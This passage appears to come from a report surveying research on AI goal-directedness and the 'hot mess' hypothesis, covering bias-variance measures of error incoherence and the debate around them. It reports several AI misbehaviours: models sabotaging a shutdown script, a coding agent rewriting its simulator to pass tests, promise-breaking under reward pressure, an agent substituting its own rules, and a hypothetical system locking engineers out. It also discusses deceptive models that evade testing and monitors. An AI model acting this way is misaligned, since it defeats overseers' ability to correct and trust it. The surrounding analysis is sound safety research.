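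The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. In their simplest example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. An observer with no theory about the mouse would give each direction a probability of one half. An observer who assumed that the mouse wants cheese but sometimes slips could do better, and the measure is the size of that improvement on a logarithmic scale:

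goal-directedness = average of [ln P(action | goal) − ln(1/n)].

Here n is the number of available actions. P(action | goal) comes from a model of a noisy chooser that favours actions with higher expected utility, with the noise set to best fit the behaviour. The mouse scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score zero. A mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because the cheese predicts its movements just as well.

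Shah's twitching robot is a problem for any such measure, because every fixed behaviour looks perfectly goal-directed if the goal can refer to the behaviour itself. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the researcher choose which variables the goal may concern, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. The score then depends on that choice, so a system may score low even if it steers strongly towards something the researcher left out.

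Researchers tested the measure on agents crossing a small simulated grid beside a cliff. The score fell as the agents' moves became more random. It also fell for perfect agents when the target area grew, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. Calculating the score requires running different strategies in the same environment, which is much harder outside a toy world.

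### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

A low score on that measure could mean that a system has no goal, or that it is bad at reaching the one it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these by comparing a model's result with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result its abilities allow − random result).

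Suppose that stacking two blocks at random gives a 15 cm tower on average, and that a model measures well enough to build an 18 cm tower but builds a 17 cm one. Its score is 2/3. A model that measured badly could still score 1 if it fully used the ability it had.

The researchers gave eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tasks with three to five simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Its measuring tool had errors of around 10%, but it could measure the blocks any number of times. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with random disturbances and irrelevant Wikipedia passages. The researchers also tested each component ability separately, then simulated how well an agent would do if it fully used all of them.

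Most models fell short, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not eliminate the shortfall. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly general property of the models.

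The experiment measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in its prompt. If a developer trained the model to keep its answers short, a careless measurement could reflect that competing aim. The experiment did not test for goals that a system brings to the task, which are the Goals the rational-agent argument concerns. The models are also old by now, and the researchers left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's responses.

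*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined both the behaviour and the internal representations of a newer model, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, as it found its way through mazes drawn as text. The model chose the best move less often in larger and more cluttered mazes, but rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key in every run. With the door gone, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. A learned association between keys and progress is a likelier explanation for this than instrumental convergence, because the key, though a resource, could not help the model reach its goal.

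The researchers could use the model's internal activity to reconstruct a rough map of the maze, including where the model represented itself and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. A move that looks pointless in the real maze can therefore make sense given the model's mistaken map, and an observer who saw only the moves might wrongly conclude that the model had stopped pursuing the goal.

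### The hot mess hypothesis

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" hypothesis, which holds that the more intelligent an agent is, the less its behaviour looks like the pursuit of any single goal. If this is true, a superintelligent system would be less likely to pursue a wrong goal single-mindedly enough to take over the world.

Sohl-Dickstein's evidence was a small survey. Four people listed 60 AI models, living things, well-known humans and institutions. A group of five ranked them all by intelligence, and a separate group of six ranked them by coherence. Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein regarded this as a pilot study, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. The coherence question combined several ideas, including whether one utility function explains an entity's behaviour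 and whether the entity undermines itself. These can differ, since a large company can have hundreds of aims without undermining any of them. Raters may also have mistaken complicated goals for disorder, since a sea anemone's aims are easier to guess than a crow's.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, moved from opinions to measurements. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the co-authors. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average:

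error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / error.

For a set of questions, error incoherence is the sum of the variance on each question divided by the total error. A value of 0 means that the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 means that its errors come entirely from variation between runs.

A model gets a yes/no question wrong with probability p, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average score is p below the target, so bias² is p². The variance of the score is p(1 − p), and the two add up to p. Error incoherence is the variance divided by this sum, p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p. A model that is wrong 40% of the time has an error incoherence of 0.6, and one that is wrong 10% of the time has 0.9.

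These figures agree with two of the paper's definitions, the one for coding tests and the one based on the Brier score, which measures squared error in probabilities. The main multiple-choice results use a third definition, based on KL divergence. If the model answers with a single letter, this definition gives almost exactly 1 in both cases, because the average it uses consists almost entirely of the model's most frequent answer. If that answer is correct, the bias vanishes and all the error counts as variance. Hägele and colleagues report that the definitions led to qualitatively similar results.

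Under the first two definitions, a model whose error rate falls from 40% to 10% becomes more "incoherent", even though it now gives its usual answer 90% of the time instead of 60%. This happens because the measure describes the makeup of the remaining errors, regardless of how many there are.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, usually running each question at least 30 times. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 software problems for an agent to fix, and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objective.

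On every type of task, error incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty may explain part of the increase. To control for this, the researchers compared longer-than-median runs with shorter ones on the same question. The longer runs had much higher error incoherence, although accuracy was about the same. Longer reasoning could cause the incoherence, but a model that gets confused may also reason for longer as a result.

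Harder tasks produce more mistakes, but more mistakes do not by themselves raise the ratio, and in the yes/no formula they lower it. The main result is therefore less obvious than some readers thought. The models' answers varied, though they could have made the same mistake every time, as students who share a misconception do. When the researchers asked an open-ended question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 answered differently in nearly every run, which is hard to reconcile with a settled plan to survive.

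Giving models a larger reasoning budget improved their accuracy and slightly reduced error incoherence for all except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers had a stronger effect. In the yes/no example with 40% wrong answers, bias² is 0.16 and the variance is 0.24. Averaging eight independent answers cuts the variance to 0.03 and leaves the bias unchanged, so error incoherence drops from 0.6 to about 0.16. This pattern held in tests of o4-mini with groups of up to 32 answers. An agent cannot use averaging to correct an irreversible action it has already taken, such as deleting a database.

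Model size had no consistent effect on error incoherence. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models had lower error incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy.

The rise was clearer in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The researchers trained these from scratch, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a simple optimiser that steps towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. They then ran each network from 4,096 starting points and recorded where it ended up. Larger networks finished closer to the bottom on average, but their bias shrank faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

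### The dispute over what the measure means

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a February 2026 forum post, objects that this is not incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score close to the maximum while making hardly any errors, and a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as coherent. The critic also points out that the smallest transformers missed the bottom of the bowl because they lacked ability, not because they had a different target, so their bias is a poor stand-in for a misaligned goal.

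The critic was harsher about the accompanying blog post, where Hägele and colleagues illustrated their conclusion with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The experiments used exam questions and small networks, so they are a weak basis for forecasts about superintelligence.

A co-author accepted that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. This property is separate from how many errors a model makes and from whether the errors within a single run are consistent with each other. The team revised both texts to use "error-incoherence", but the conference listing of *The Hot Mess of AI* still has the original term.

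Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, which he said the team had put together hastily, but he defended the paper. He agreed that the effect of model size was complicated, but said that the effect of task length was extremely robust and that people will give more capable models longer tasks. He expects measured trends in errors to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. He also rejected the charge that the paper ignores deceptive AI, arguing that a system secretly working towards its own goal would keep producing an outcome its designers do not want, which would appear as bias.

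That last reply holds only if the tests detect the system misbehaving. A model that behaves well until deployment would make only unintended mistakes in testing, and those could vary as much as any other model's.

The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. All of them had a clear target, which Hägele and colleagues believe matched what the models' training had rewarded. They expect bias to dominate where the training objective is wrong, because more capable models would pursue that objective more accurately. The coding agent that loosens the grid's thresholds is an example, and the promise-breaking test on o3 is a rough one. If the test counts as a single yes/no question, reinforcement learning made that failure more systematic, with error incoherence falling from 0.6 in the early version to 0.13 in the late one when the models believed the grader rewarded finishing the task.

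### Measurements from late 2026

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the hot mess data and found that error incoherence can rise just because a model becomes more accurate. In an invented example, a small model answers ten questions ten times each. It gets two questions wrong every time and each of the other eight wrong twice. That makes 36 errors, of which 16 are departures from its usual answer, so its error incoherence on the KL definition is about 16/36, or 0.44. A larger model gets each question wrong only once in ten attempts. All 10 of its errors are departures from its usual answer, so it scores about 1.

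Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the same answers, including how often two runs disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. This removes most of the support for the idea that larger language models fail more erratically, but it does not undermine the result about reasoning length. Accuracy was lower on questions with longer reasoning, so an effect that raises the score of accurate models cannot easily explain that result.

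Their own experiment comes closest to a test of the hot mess hypothesis on newer models. They wrote 175 questions with clear answers or high stakes, to rule out ambiguity and indifference as innocent reasons for varied answers. Ambiguity mattered in an earlier study by other researchers, in which models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work. Most of this resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. As an example of indifference, GPT-4o chose a neutral option every time when a different group added one to questions about whose lives to save.

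Each model answered every question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into positions that no one could sincerely hold at the same time. The 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. They kept to a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

Models with narrow extra training did far worse. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions. Another, trained to take on the identity of Adolf Hitler, was as likely to name Hitler when users asked who *they* were as when they asked who it was. Researchers often use such models as stand-ins for misaligned AI, and the persona selection model draws on the insecure-code results. Graham and colleagues doubt that a model whose identity changes between runs can represent an agent with a stable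 bad goal. The insecure-code version also became worse at mathematics, so lost ability may explain some of its contradictions.

Low scores do not prove that the standard models are consistent, because companies train them on much the same topics as the questions cover, and 20 runs would miss rare contradictions. Graham and colleagues also switched off reasoning for most of the models and gave none of them long tasks, so the experiment does not test the strongest hot mess result. Zhou and Ackerman's study of whether models act on their preferences has a similar gap, because they could not afford to test the latest frontier models.

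Evidence about the effect of reasoning is mixed. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares models with and without reasoning and finds that reasoning makes errors rarer but more often identical. Voting among eight answers added only 1.1 percentage points of accuracy for reasoning models, compared with 3.5 for the others, largely because the reasoning models had fewer errors left to correct. Hägele and colleagues also found that a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error incoherence, but at a given budget, errors were more incoherent in unusually long runs.

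A single ratio cannot describe all the ways agents fail. Another forum post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the failures behind the measure have different causes and need different remedies. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) audits 100 failed runs by twelve models. In 24 runs, the agent's behaviour collapsed, for example into a loop of identical commands. This happened in 14 of the 18 runs by Qwen and Gemma models but in only 12% of those by frontier models. In another 25 runs, the agent replaced a rule in the project's documents with one of its own and defended it through repeated submissions. Such an agent is consistently wrong within a run, even if it would invent a different rule in the next one.

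### Erratic and still effective

Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged in 2023 that a more intelligent system might achieve more even if it is less coherent. He treated a system's effectiveness as roughly its capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently. On an arbitrary scale, a system with a capability of 100 that applies 80% of it coherently achieves 80, while one with a capability of 1,000 that applies 30% achieves 300.

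Varied errors are also easier to correct than repeated ones. Suppose a task has 50 steps and an agent fails each step 10% of the time. Without corrections, it completes the task in 0.5% of attempts. If it can notice and undo each failure and try a step up to three times, with independent errors, all three tries fail only 0.1% of the time, and the agent completes the task in 95% of attempts. An agent that made the same mistake on every try would gain nothing from retrying. A model with high error incoherence may therefore need only a good checking procedure and the ability to undo its mistakes to pursue its goal reliably, whether that goal is good or bad.

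Variation can be part of a good strategy. Gwern, in a comment on the critical post, observed that the best way to play many games is to randomise. An intruder who got into a network by a different route each time would look erratic if we compared the commands used, but consistent if we compared the outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues warned about this dependence on the choice of variables.

Differences between runs can also hide steady pursuit of a goal within each run. If the simulated control system in the earlier example locks the engineers out in 30% of continuations, its error incoherence is 0.7. That counts as mostly inconsistent failure, even though the system keeps control of the grid in every continuation where it locks them out.

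### Planning for accidents and for wrong goals

If the failures of advanced AI resemble industrial accidents, safety engineers already know many of the remedies. They can repeat tests, compare independent answers, slow down irreversible actions, and repair the system when it fails, as with Carlsmith's controller that left one of two towns without power. Sohl-Dickstein then expects less danger of a sudden betrayal, because an incoherent system would show its faults at every stage of development. Rare faults could still escape notice. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs has about a 0.3% chance of appearing in 30 tests, but would occur around 100 times in a million uses. Hägele and colleagues would shift research towards reward hacking and badly specified goals, and away from restraining a perfect optimiser with a goal nobody trained it to pursue.

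If failures come from consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, several of those remedies stop working. Eight copies of the model would vote for the same harmful plan, and a ninth copy acting as a monitor might approve it. A clean test record would be weaker evidence of safety, since the model could be waiting for a better opportunity. Engineers would need safeguards that work even when the model looks for ways around them, and tests that change what the model believes it can gain.

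One model may have both problems, so it helps to know which one caused an incident. Investigators could rerun the situation many times and then block the route that the agent took. If they stop the grid's coding agent from rewriting the simulator and it goes back to routine maintenance with ordinary mistakes, the original failure was probably closer to an accident. If it finds a second way to pass the tests without fixing the software, and a third when they block that one, it is pursuing a high score.
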